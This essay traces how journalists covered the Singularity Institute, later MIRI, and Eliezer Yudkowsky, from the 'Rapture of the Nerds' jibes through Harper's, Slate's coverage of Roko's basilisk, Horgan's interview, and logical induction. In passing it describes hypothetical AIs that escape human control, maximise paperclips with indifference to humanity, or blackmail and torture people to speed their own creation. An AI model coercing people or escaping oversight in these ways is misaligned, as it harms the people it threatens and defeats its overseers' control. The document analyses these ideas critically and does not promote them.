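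The comparison soon spread beyond Kurzweil's critics in the press. In July 2009 The New York Times quoted the AI researcher Eric Horvitz as saying "Technologists are replacing religion". In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, Strudelkugel, a user of the news site Slashdot, picked this out as the article's best line. The same year, the journalist John Horgan wrote an essay called "Science Cult". Zimmer quoted its warning about "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science" and wrote of a "technorapture". At the 2010 Summit, the environmentalist Stewart Brand told The Independent that "Rapture of the Nerds" was a correct description. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traced the belief in transcendent machines to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and listed IEEE Spectrum among the publications that had helped spread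 that belief.

Believers in the Singularity resented comparisons to the Rapture. Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* protested that the Rapture is about God, while the Singularity is based wholly on science. This misses the point, because the critics were comparing what the two groups hoped for, and people can hope for paradise without believing in God. Still, a resemblance to religion can't settle whether a smarter-than-human machine is possible or dangerous.

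Maisonneuve's writer noticed that the institute was wary of sounding too religious and that it described the future in deliberately flat language, as "a genuinely nice place to live". Its president, Vassar, was less careful. While hosting the 2010 Summit, he told The Independent's reporter that either robots would kill you and everyone you loved or you would live forever. He said it with "a hint of mischief", but the quotation was well suited to a journalist looking for an apocalypse and a paradise.

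In 2012 the press extended the comparison to the rationalists. That July the New York Observer ran a cover feature by Nitasha Tiku, *Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set*. When a LessWrong member posted a link to it, Yudkowsky removed the link, calling the article "tabloid reporting" and explaining that the site did not reward trolling with publicity or a better Google ranking. The member later restored the link in a form that would not help the article's ranking. Readers disagreed about whether Tiku had been unkind. In the discussion, *Article about LW Faith Hope and Singularity*, one found the feature "very nice" and said it took the community seriously and made its members sound as if they were having fun. Another replied with a story about a boy at school who often failed to notice that the other children were mocking him. Yudkowsky's response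 probably did the community little good, since several members objected more to the missing link than to the article. At least one person had joined LessWrong after reading the article.

Popper's article appeared in The Verge on 22 October 2012, with "rapture of the nerds" in its web address. The phrase was already in circulation because the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross had discussed their book *The Rapture of the Nerds* online that September. Popper wrote that he had not come away thinking the Singularity Institute was "some kind of apocalyptic cult". He also wrote that the institute used fear to solicit support, and that making "a religion of rationality" could lead very smart people to embrace insane-sounding ideas.

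LessWrong readers objected to the sentence about the cult even though it cleared the institute. One suspected that in print it would have come after "continued on page 63", where few people would reach it. Another wondered how many readers would remember the word "didn't" a week later. Readers also disliked the line about a religion of rationality because it implied that too much reasoning was bad for people. One who resented the whole approach wrote a parody comparing The Verge to *Mein Kampf*. But others thought the article was good by the standards of the press, and one noticed no factual errors.

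The objection has some force, since denying that an organisation is a cult tends to make people wonder whether it is one. But Horgan and others had already been calling the movement a cult for three years, and Popper, who had spent a weekend with these people and disagreed, was right to tell his readers so.

The writer R. U. Sirius, who attended the same Summit, had nearly the opposite complaint. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he found the event so dry that by bedtime he couldn't remember anything he had heard. He regretted the absence of artists, sex and ecstatic states of mind, and wrote that rapture seemed to be "well off the map".

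### Confusion with Kurzweil and Singularity University

The religious lines in The Verge that annoyed LessWrong readers included a first-time attendee's remark to Popper that Kurzweil's arrival on stage was "definitely a Jesus moment". The institute had encouraged such reverence for years. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that the master of ceremonies at the 2009 Summit introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there, and its correspondent thought there was some truth in this.

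Yet Yudkowsky had been arguing with Kurzweil since the early 2000s. Maisonneuve's writer described how Yudkowsky used to get up in the audience at futurist meetings and ask whether the Singularity would be good or bad, and what people could do about it. Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky complained on his mailing list that Kurzweil was using the word "Singularity" to sell the idea that progress would carry on as before. Yudkowsky thought the result might be terrible and that somebody had to intervene. Kurzweil nevertheless became an adviser to the institute and then joined its board. The writer thought both sides gained, because Kurzweil got a link to the activists and the institute got his fame and contacts.

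Journalists then had some excuse for treating Kurzweil and the institute as one. Both Wohlsen and Zimmer called him "director of the Singularity Institute". He was a director, as a member of the board, but most readers would have thought he ran the institute, which was the job of Emerson and later of Vassar. Wohlsen followed the phrase with Kurzweil's prediction that the Singularity would arrive in 2029, so the institute seemed to be predicting that date too.

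Singularity University added to the confusion in 2008. Kurzweil founded it with Peter Diamandis, the head of the X Prize Foundation, to teach executives and entrepreneurs about new technology on a NASA campus near San Francisco. In June 2010 The New York Times published a long business feature about it, Ashlee Vance's *Merely Human?* Vance began with a nine-day, $15,000 course at which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin appeared via a robot. Vance then described Kurzweil's 150 pills a day and his hope of bringing back his dead father, and called the Singularity a "quasi-religious answer to the Fountain of Youth". The article presented Thiel as a "devotee" who saw no good future without the Singularity.

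Vance never mentioned the Singularity Institute or Yudkowsky, although Thiel was by then one of the institute's best-known donors. He listed "technologists who fear a runaway artificial intelligence" with environmentalists and religious groups as opponents of the whole idea. Readers who later heard of the Singularity Institute would have assumed that it promoted Kurzweil's optimism, when its staff were among the technologists who feared runaway AI. Vance came closest to describing the disagreement when he quoted Hughes, who said that plenty of people thought Kurzweil had "hijacked" the term. Vance correctly added that people who came across the Singularity in business were most likely to meet Kurzweil's version.

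Reactions to Vance's article depended on what people already thought. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* called it "fairly respectful". Horgan's *Singularity Schtick*, on Scientific American's website, called it an "enormous puff piece" for a cult. People easily mixed up Yudkowsky's camp with Kurzweil's. Horgan admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he had once interviewed Yudkowsky on the assumption that he was Kurzweil's disciple. *Is "The Singularity" The Elite Geeks' Version Of "The Rapture"?*, on Tom Foremski's site Silicon Valley Watcher, cited Vance's account of rich people seeking eternal life and asked whether this was salvation for a select few.

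On LessWrong, readers complained that Vance had given Kurzweil far too much space and had conflated several different ideas. One reader had heard that nobody contacted Michael Anissimov, who would normally have handled the institute's press. Another suggested that the institute might have to drop the word "singularity" because people now associated it with utopian stories about the future, and somebody pointed out that this would mean changing the institute's name.

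It did so in January 2013, but old associations remained at first. The day after the announcement, mathbabe's blog post *Singularity Institute and Google what are their plans* (2013) treated the institute and Kurzweil, who had just gone to work for Google, as parts of the same enterprise.

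## Harper's Magazine, 2015: "Come With Us If You Want to Live"

In June 2013, the journalist Sam Frank met Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, at a New York conference where Kurzweil was the keynote speaker. Frank had left a talk on the transformation of humankind when Vassar asked what he had thought of it. Vassar was soon telling Frank how he would save the world. A month later, Frank flew to California to see the institute, by then called MIRI. Harper's published his long report, *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, in January 2015.

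The title of Frank's article adapts a line from the *Terminator* films. Its subtitle was "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley", and the issue's cover carried the line "Power and paranoia in Silicon Valley".

### A socialist goes to California

Frank wrote in the first person and declared his politics early. He was a "democratic-socialist introvert" who had gone to socialist summer camp. In October 2011 he joined an Occupy Wall Street march out of curiosity and was handcuffed on the Brooklyn Bridge that afternoon. He kept returning to the protesters' camp because people there seemed to be working out how to organise themselves. After the police cleared it, he came across notes by Blake Masters, a law student, on lectures that Peter Thiel had given at Stanford. Thiel had written in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Frank found the rhetoric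 repellent but kept reading. Masters linked to LessWrong, which Frank also tried but gave up on because it seemed "written as if for aliens".

He therefore came to MIRI through Thiel, with a question about power left over from Occupy. Much of his article is about who should run the world, and only a few paragraphs discuss whether AI is dangerous.

In *Call Them Rationalists*, the blogger befriendjamin examined how quickly this opening wins a reader's trust. Frank admits to his own youthful idealism, and as the people he meets become stranger, he is the only normal person left for readers to rely on. One drawback, which the blogger doesn't mention, is that when Frank fails to follow something, readers are likely to conclude that it makes no sense.

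### The office in Berkeley

At MIRI, Frank found young men sprawled on beanbags among whiteboards "half black with equations". He had come "costumed" in a T-shirt from a number-theory camp he attended at fifteen. The front of the shirt summarized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky arrived late and took him to an empty office with mismatched chairs. Frank noted his glasses and short, dark beard, and wrote that his "heavy body seemed slightly alien to him". Yudkowsky kept grimacing while he thought, as if he did not fully control his face.

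Frank asked Yudkowsky what he was working on. Yudkowsky asked whether the shirt accurately reflected Frank's abilities and whether he should "start blabbing math". Frank wrote, "Eight minutes of probability and game theory followed." He then quoted Yudkowsky saying that in the very long run you want to solve all the problems of a stable, self-improving, benevolent AI, "and then you want to build one".

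Those eight minutes were about the institute's actual work. MIRI had announced three months earlier that it would concentrate on mathematics, and Frank was seeing the result. He had more mathematical background than most reporters, and he had a recorder with him. But readers learned only that there were equations and that Yudkowsky talked about them for a long time. A sentence or two on a single problem, such as how a program could trust a successor that reasons the way it does, would have told them what the young men on the beanbags were doing.

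Frank gave more space to the next visitor, a college student who wandered in with a copy of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* while Frank and Yudkowsky were discussing literature. The student asked Yudkowsky to write "I am who I am" in it and sign. "Alrighty," said Yudkowsky, and signed. Frank didn't mention that the student's phrase is close to God's answer to Moses in the Book of Exodus. Yudkowsky guessed correctly that Frank had not read the book and warned him that it made some people read for sixty hours straight. Frank had tried it and hated it. He tried again that autumn and called it an "unending, self-satisfied parable about rationality and transhumanism, with jokes". On LessWrong, a fan of the book thought this was the best summary ever.

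As they stood up to leave, Yudkowsky suggested that Frank turn his recorder back on. "This is the New Enlightenment," he said. He said the old project was finished because people now had science, and his side was taking on the next part. In 2001 Yudkowsky had complained to McCullagh that there was too much about him and too little about Friendly AI. This time he volunteered a remark about his movement's place in history.

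### How much of the argument came across

Frank explained the danger in a few sentences, better than most of the reporters at the Summits had. He used the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 example of a superintelligence that makes paperclips, and made clear that such a machine could be dangerous just by being indifferent to humanity, a point the Associated Press had blurred in 2007. He reported that Yudkowsky wanted a group of highly rational mathematicians, philosophers and programmers to work out how to make an AI that shares human values before an indifferent one escaped human control.

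Frank also described "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for choosing those values. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wanted to be, and would adopt that as its goal, so nobody would have to settle moral philosophy first. Frank called this "some kind of Whiggish Pangloss machine", meaning that it takes moral progress for granted. He then asked whether even one person's wishes would fit together, let alone humanity's. This is a good objection, because if people's considered wishes conflict, the AI has no single goal to adopt. Frank had spent part of an afternoon with Yudkowsky but printed no reply from him.

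On the institute's credibility, Frank wrote that people who study AI had reached no consensus on whether an intelligence explosion was possible, or on whether a "heroic team of rationalists" would be the best defence against one. This was fair, but he named no researcher on either side. The closest he came to citing an expert was a Google scientist who worked on neural networks and was his roommate at the rationality workshop he attended after visiting MIRI. The scientist called the participants the nicest people you'd ever meet, then wondered whether effective, rational people would be there at all, but neither remark addressed the argument about AI.

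Frank described a kind of hesitation that few portraits of MIRI's circle include. The probabilities had persuaded Benja, a German student Frank had seen at MIRI, but he said that part of his brain still called the argument "crazy talk". He gave humanity only about a 30 percent chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion.

MIRI's revenue had passed $1 million for the first time in 2012, and Frank credited its support to Yudkowsky's rhetorical ability "as much as to any technical skill". This is a plausible explanation of how the institute found supporters, since several of its larger donors had discovered it through the Harry Potter story. But Frank left out the technical work, so he gave little evidence for the remark as a judgement of Yudkowsky's technical skill.

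He added that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a handful of others had alerted more and more people in technology to the danger. His example was a worried tweet by Elon Musk, who had just read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so it is better evidence of Bostrom's influence than of MIRI's. Three months earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had defended the institute in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), reasoning that very few people had held this strange idea in 2000, that an organisation had set out to spread it, and that it had spread. But Alexander also had difficulty isolating MIRI's influence. He conceded that Thiel, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Jaan Tallinn of Skype might have pushed for the same AI ethics board at Google if none of them had ever heard of MIRI.

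### Vassar, Atherton and Ethereum

The most provocative statements about power in Frank's report come from Vassar, who had left the institute to start a medical company more than a year before they met. Vassar told Frank, while driving him back to his hotel one night, that certain skills had survived in only about one person in three thousand. He wanted those people to lead the way through a "fairly total cultural transition" between 2020 and 2035. He dismissed Occupy as a protest with no goals and no theory of how the world is. When Frank gently pressed him on his elitism, Vassar replied that it was unfortunate that the people who preserved this cultural heritage were so unappealing to everyone else. Frank wrote that he had actually meant that rationalism was itself "a failure of the imagination".

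In January 2014 Frank went to a mansion in Atherton, in Silicon Valley, for an event called the Day of the Idealist. "Everyone was a capitalist; everyone was postpolitical," he wrote. In the article's ugliest scene, a friend who came with him argued with guests who had proposed that employers hire prostitutes for mathematicians, to save them wasting hours in bars. Frank does not say that MIRI was involved in the event, but he has spent several pages moving among Thiel's lectures, LessWrong and start-up founders, and a reader could easily take them all for one group.

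Frank found more to like in Ethereum, a system then in development that would let people make binding agreements through software, without a bank or company as an intermediary. He imagined a group of friends using it to set up a mutual-aid society. Each member would pay into a contract that would automatically release money to anyone injured or out of work. He thought that if Thiel and his peers believed too much in the power of an elite, Ethereum offered an answer.

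Yet its inventor, Vitalik Buterin, came from much the same world. Frank reported that Buterin had read Yudkowsky's posts and his Harry Potter story, which Buterin thought "a really good book", and that he would soon receive a $100,000 fellowship from Thiel. He also called himself a libertarian.

The jokes that open and close the article also come from Ethereum. At a meeting in Manhattan, a young man asks how much risk there is of Skynet, the malign AI in *The Terminator*. In the last scene, Buterin puts on mirrored sunglasses in Skynet's honour. Frank had explained that MIRI's argument did not depend on a malign AI, but the article's title and ending both refer to the film.

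### Were they libertarians?

"Apocalyptic" is a reasonable word for people who thought AI might destroy humanity. "Libertarian" is harder to justify, and Frank's own evidence counts against it. He used a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers mostly for its oddities. He reported that 42 were "futarchists", who want betting markets to choose policies, and that 40 were reactionaries, a group in which he included fascists and monarchists. Frank, a democratic socialist, felt he was among aliens, but he left out the answers to the survey's main question about politics, in which socialists outnumbered libertarians. Liberals made up 35.5 percent of respondents, socialists 30.7 percent (502 people) and libertarians 26.7 percent (437 people).

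Other years were similar. Libertarians made up 30.3 percent in the *2012 Survey Results* and 25.2 percent in the *2014 Survey Results*, behind liberals both times. A quarter or more is still a high proportion, and Frank was right that libertarian ideas were common there.

The survey is weak evidence for or against MIRI, because most LessWrong readers had little to do with the institute. At least three quarters of those who answered the question about donations to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality had given nothing. Frank also handled some of the other numbers loosely, giving the respondents' average IQ as 138.2 without mentioning that fewer than a third of them had reported one.

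The main political claim in the body of the article is that Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky all "take it on faith" that corporate capitalism, left unchecked a little longer, will bring widespread abundance. Frank quotes nothing from Yudkowsky to support this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Frank's own account of Yudkowsky's views, in which technical progress ends in disaster unless somebody solves a very hard problem first. The future Frank has in mind, with plunging prices, drone deliveries and monopolies like Google running the infrastructure, is one he had pieced together from technology journalism and venture capitalists.

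The libertarian label has some basis. Thiel was a donor and a friend of Yudkowsky, and one LessWrong reader suspected that the community's leaders were more libertarian than its members. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky in the Scientific American interview what he would do first as "King of the World", Yudkowsky began with an observation he had once made about libertarians. But MIRI's programme was distinct from its founder's opinions. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI's representatives said that it had handed community-building and rationality training to other groups and that technical research gave it more traction with academics. None of these activities was an economic policy. MIRI's later demand that governments halt frontier AI development is close to the opposite of libertarianism.

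Frank had a stronger case on elitism. MIRI wanted an AI that would serve everyone's wishes, but a small team would have to design it. Yudkowsky had told him "you want to build one", and Frank didn't ask who "you" was. Holden Karnofsky in effect did, in the same conversation in October, when he asked whether MIRI should mainly aim to build its own friendly AI or to produce research that anybody could use. An answer from Yudkowsky would have shown Harper's readers the political stakes, whatever party he preferred.

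### The argument on LessWrong

A LessWrong member posted a long excerpt from the middle of the article, leaving out most of the material on Occupy and Ethereum, and the post drew more than 150 comments. Frank joined the discussion and said he had not written the headlines, though he did not expect readers to judge his intentions without them. He had wanted to get people "up to half-speed" on complicated ideas so that a better discussion could follow. He did not consider MIRI and the rationalists typical of Silicon Valley, and thought they were an important part of the Bay Area that outsiders ignored or misunderstood. He said some readers would be put off, but others would look further and begin to find strange things more normal, as he had after months of exposure. He admitted that he still struggled with the community's combination of universalism and elitism.

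One member replied that there was no contradiction, since missionary religions also believe they have found the way and that others should follow it. The comparison shows that the position is consistent, but it doesn't address Frank's worry that the others would have no say.

One member, uneasy at seeing the site classed as libertarian, asked whether it should do more to publicise that its surveys found more liberals. Another doubted that this would help, because journalists report what their readers will find unusual, and liberals, unlike even a modest number of libertarians, would not surprise Harper's readers. As evidence, the member pointed out that no journalist had remarked on how few conservatives there were. Someone else argued that Frank had really described the group as "postpolitical", and that this was accurate for a site whose members liked to say that politics is the mind-killer.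 That reading fits the article much better than the subtitle does.

Frank called the Center for Applied Rationality "overhygienic", meaning that its people were too careful about how they formed beliefs. Its president, Julia Galef, took the word literally and defended offering hand sanitiser to forty people who were sharing food.

The sharpest complaint was about the descriptions of people's bodies and clothes. One member said that the awkward personal details came close to character assassination, and that a reporter could have done the same to Alan Turing. The member also thought readers would remember a man who couldn't control his face long after they had forgotten the argument. Another agreed that the article was mildly bad publicity, particularly for an institute that needed to persuade computer scientists. But others found it affectionate, and one called it the best article yet about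 their subculture. A member who had expected worse noted that Frank had at least not explained Roko's basilisk, a notorious thought experiment from the site. Several people thought the full text was kinder than the excerpt.

befriendjamin, who was on a writing residency at Lighthaven, the rationalists' event centre in Berkeley, reported that people there still widely derided the article, and felt that Frank was making fun of his subjects, most of all in the physical descriptions. Frank was also unflattering about Buterin, whose invention he admired, describing his jug ears, "acned forehead" and peeling shoe. But he spent several paragraphs on what Buterin's invention would do, and only one sentence on the mathematics at MIRI.

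## Slate, Scientific American and Vanity Fair, 2014 to 2017

In July 2014, six months before Harper's published Frank's report, the online magazine Slate introduced many readers to the institute's circle with David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The article was about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment involving torture that a member of LessWrong had posted four years earlier. When the article appeared, MIRI had been concentrating on mathematics for more than a year. Over the next two years, Slate, Scientific American and The New York Times Magazine told readers a good deal about Yudkowsky but very little about what his institute's researchers were trying to prove.

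### The argument Roko posted

The basilisk grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the version in LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk*, both players get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, recommends it. But if a player faces an exact copy of herself, both will make the same move, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because it treats the copy's choice as independent of hers.

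Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that its copy's choice will match its own. If two agents reason this way and each knows that the other does, they can cooperate without a binding contract, even if they live at different times.

Roko noticed that threats might work across time as well. Imagine that Alice is alive now and Bob is a program somebody will run in the future. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Alice can read Bob's code, she already knows this, so the threat can influence her before Bob exists.

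In July 2010 Roko applied the idea to Yudkowsky's own proposal, an AI that would carry out humanity's considered wishes. Roko suggested that because such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible, it might have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. It would target people who had thought about the argument, since they were the most likely to model its reasoning well enough for the threat to influence them. Like the legendary basilisk, which kills with a glance, the post supposedly endangered readers who understood it.

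Roko concluded that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky wanted. Editors at RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, had trouble following the reasoning and thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme.

Most of the LessWrong members who commented rejected the argument, reasoning that once the AI exists, torturing people for their past choices can't make it exist any sooner and would waste resources. Yudkowsky later pointed out that this reply relies on causal decision theory, which he and others had challenged. He objected to the argument for a different reason. A blackmailer does best if its victim believes the threat and it never has to carry it out, so a victim would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to be sure that it wasn't bluffing. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth" had that knowledge. People can also adopt a policy of never giving in, which removes the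 reason to threaten them. Nobody has proved that an agent following Yudkowsky's theory, or any related one, would give in to blackmail.

### How the deletion made it news

Yudkowsky answered Roko partly in capital letters, calling him an idiot and telling him not to think in detail about distant blackmailers. He said he was banning the post because one person at the Singularity Institute was, by Roko's account, having terrible nightmares about the idea, and because people who thought about such threats in enough detail could give a superintelligence a motive to carry them out. He deleted the post and the discussion under it, and kept the subject off the site for several years.

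The ban made the argument famous. A few months later, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote that LessWrong was censoring an idea so horrible that knowing it made it more likely to come true, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." LessWrong members could not explain their views on their own site, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for years.

By June 2014, a month before Slate's article appeared, the story had reached the discussion site MetaFilter. A post there, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), quoted a report that some people had suffered serious distress, and that some were trying to erase evidence of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct and torture them. According to the report, Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work but refused to explain why.

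Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought that Roko's scenario might be right, but he was afraid that some variant nobody had yet thought of might be. He saw no reason to leave the post up, since readers had nothing to gain from any version. He was also indignant that Roko believed he had found an idea that would hurt anyone who heard it, and had promptly put it on the public internet.

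His original comment supports only part of this. In it he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough to be in danger, and was not sure he knew enough himself. But he also wrote that people have to be really clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and complained that someone clever enough to do it had not been clever enough to keep quiet. A reader in 2010 could fairly have concluded that he thought the post itself was dangerous. The comment did not show that other members agreed with him.

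### What Slate told its readers

Auerbach was more accurate about Yudkowsky than RationalWiki's editor had been. He wrote that Yudkowsky did not think the basilisk existed or would ever exist, and that he censored the subject because he considered the idea dangerous. This is close to Yudkowsky's own explanation.

Auerbach was less careful about everyone else. He wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises, which made the basilisk "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them. On its page about the affair, LessWrong objects that no article making such claims has cited any evidence except the ban. The community is defending itself there, but the objection looks justified. LessWrong quotes one of its users, Gwern, who reported that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. That is compatible with the reports of distress, because a few frightened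 people on a large forum are enough to produce them. Auerbach also repeated a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism", a gibe at the members that had no bearing on whether the argument worked.

Auerbach connected the basilisk to MIRI's field of research through timeless decision theory. The connection was real, since decision-making is one of the main subjects of agent foundations. Yudkowsky studied it because he thought that people who don't fully understand how an ideal agent should choose may build AI systems that behave erratically or are hard to predict. Auerbach wrote that once people commit themselves to the theory, thinking about the basilisk makes it more likely to happen. He also assumed that a rational AI would blackmail them. His account made unfinished research sound like a religious belief that put its followers in danger.

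The story kept circulating after the ban ended, and became more closely associated with the institute. In RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the AI's victims are people who "weren't MIRI-style effective altruists", although Roko had written about donations to reduce existential risk in general. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* covered the subject as celebrity news. Wikipedia's article, *Roko's basilisk*, now discusses the Zizians, a small group on the fringe of the rationalist community whose members have faced charges over several killings. It quotes Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, who said that believing AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody is "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her worry deserves attention, but people can hold that belief without having heard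 of the basilisk.

### Horgan lets Yudkowsky answer

John Horgan began his 2016 interview with Yudkowsky for Scientific American by writing that he was perpetually astonished by smart people who believed things he found preposterous. His examples were Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan had also interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, on the video site Bloggingheads.tv, and had taken him for Kurzweil's disciple. He admitted that the earlier interview "didn't go well". He now called Yudkowsky "no one's follower", a stubbornly original theorist with the arrogance of a self-taught man, and said this was part of his charm.

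After that introduction he printed questions and answers. Asked how his views differed from Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky listed eleven points. He did not think anyone could predict the arrival of AI from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. He did not expect the first superhuman intelligence to come from people merging with machines, and he thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010. He said it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times, because a good outcome would take hard work. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings. Reporters at the Summits had often left readers to assume that he and Kurzweil agreed on most of this.

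Horgan also asked Yudkowsky what was wrong with his earlier description of the Singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracted people from climate change, war and inequality. The 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay had questioned believers' motives in much the same way, without printing an answer from any of them. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. He argued that some people will be escapists whether or not superintelligence is possible, so finding escapists among the believers is weak evidence against it. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in a closet, which a rational person would settle by opening the closet and looking, rather than by calling the belief childish.

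He then described what he would look for. Suppose an AI improves itself by some amount, and the improvement makes it clever enough to find another one *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, each improvement is larger than the last and the AI quickly becomes superintelligent. If *k* is below 1, the improvements shrink and the process dies out. If *k* is one half, for example, the improvements never add up to more than twice the first. Insight into the believers' characters can't show which of these is true of real AI systems.

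Yudkowsky offered some evidence that the process would not stop at the human level. Investment in computer chess kept producing stronger programs after they had passed the best humans. Human brains are not vastly bigger than those of chimpanzees, and they send signals at about a millionth of the speed of light. These are good reasons to doubt that human intelligence is the upper limit. They are weaker evidence about *k*, because human programmers improved the chess programs, which did not redesign themselves. He told Horgan that the debate was not simple and referred readers to a longer paper, which he called informal and "unfortunately probably still the best source out there".

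He also said MIRI's work would be pointless if there were no intelligence explosion, if the methods engineers develop for controlling weaker AI carried over to superhuman systems, or if all sufficiently advanced minds turned out to be good, which Yudkowsky himself had believed as a teenager. In any of these cases, he said, donors would have done better to buy mosquito nets against malaria. He thought such cases improbable. He described MIRI's mission as doing the research that, in thirty years, people would wish somebody had started thirty years earlier.

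A narrative writer would probably have cut most of this, as Frank cut the mathematics he heard in Berkeley. Horgan's format kept the steps of an argument, including the conditions under which Yudkowsky would be wrong, and readers could judge them without first reading about his appearance. It also kept an answer at odds with MIRI's present campaign. When Horgan asked what he would do as King of the World, Yudkowsky imagined a well-paid research project on an island, where people could work on AI without their publications hastening the end of the world. He did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long.

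The format also had drawbacks, as Horgan rarely pressed a point. When he asked whether superintelligences would solve the problem of consciousness, Yudkowsky said yes, and that the answer would look "embarrassingly obvious" in retrospect. Horgan then moved on to free will. He asked about cyborgs, immortality and whether machines would have sexual desires, but never asked how many people worked at MIRI or what they had proved.

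### One sentence in The New York Times Magazine

In January 2016 The New York Times Magazine published *The Happiness Code*, a mostly friendly article about rationality workshops. It mentioned MIRI as an institute Yudkowsky had founded, which had provided the workshops' original funding and shared an office with their organisers. The article described him as mostly self-taught, said he "left school after eighth grade", and noted that he had written about both polyamory and the threat of an AI that could end civilisation. It added that the workshops had become popular "despite this".

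The writer then summed up fifteen years of profiles in one sentence, describing Yudkowsky as "compulsive and rather grandiose" and "known for proclaiming the imminence of the A.I. apocalypse" and his own role as saviour. The writer supported this description with two quotations in brackets. One was the remark about the last sunrise that McCullagh had reported in Wired News, and the other was Yudkowsky's statement that his efforts could mean life or death for most of humanity.

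A LessWrong reader pointed out that both quotations dated from 2001 or earlier. The sunrise remark was poor evidence of what Yudkowsky was saying in 2016, when he told Horgan that nobody could know whether the crucial threshold was near or far. The charge of grandiosity had more support, because he had kept making large claims about his own importance. One LessWrong reader called part of the portrait a fair description, and another agreed that Yudkowsky had supplied "enough rope". Isegoria's *The Happiness Code* (2016), a blog post, reprinted the passage three weeks later without the rest of the article.

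### Vanity Fair and the arrival of Musk

By the time Maureen Dowd wrote about the dangers of AI for Vanity Fair in the spring of 2017, the subject had a far more famous spokesman in Elon Musk. Her article was about him, and Fortune (2017) recommended it on 27 March to readers who wanted to understand why he feared AI. Musk had called AI the "biggest existential threat" to humankind, and was urging Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Larry Page of Google's parent company to be careful with their experiments.

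Musk had also given millions to OpenAI, which Fortune's writer called an "ethics think tank", an odd label for an organisation whose published aim was to be a leading research institution when human-level AI came within reach. MIRI had worked on the problem for much longer, but it had no backer of comparable celebrity and no plan to compete with the big laboratories. For magazine editors, billionaires arguing with each other were an easier story than a handful of mathematicians in Berkeley.

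### A distant digit of pi

The day after Fortune's recommendation, MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) described logical induction as the institute's largest research advance so far "by a significant margin". Scott Garrabrant had developed the method for reasoning about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He had joined in December 2015, the last of the recruits who doubled MIRI's research team that year from three people to six.

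In the blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asked readers for the digit of pi in position 10 to the power of 100. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a chance of about one in ten, which seems sensible even though the digit isn't random. Its value follows from the definition of pi, and people are uncertain only because they can't do the calculation.

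Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the 87,653rd digit. In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as likely as A. If the digit is a 7, then in formal logic that fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it. The theory describes someone who already knows every consequence of everything they know, which no person or computer does.

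Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the rule with a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true, so a probability of 50 percent means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A slow background process keeps producing proofs that show which shares pay. Prices must be set so that no trader who uses a quick method of calculation and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

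Suppose the reasoner priced "this digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share each time, taking in 50 cents and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 40 cents. Over enough digits, the profit would grow without limit. If the price were stuck at 2 cents, another trader could get rich by buying. Provided the digits have no pattern that a quick method could find, a reasoner that meets the requirement must therefore end up with a price close to 10 cents, or a 10% probability, long before anyone computes the digit.

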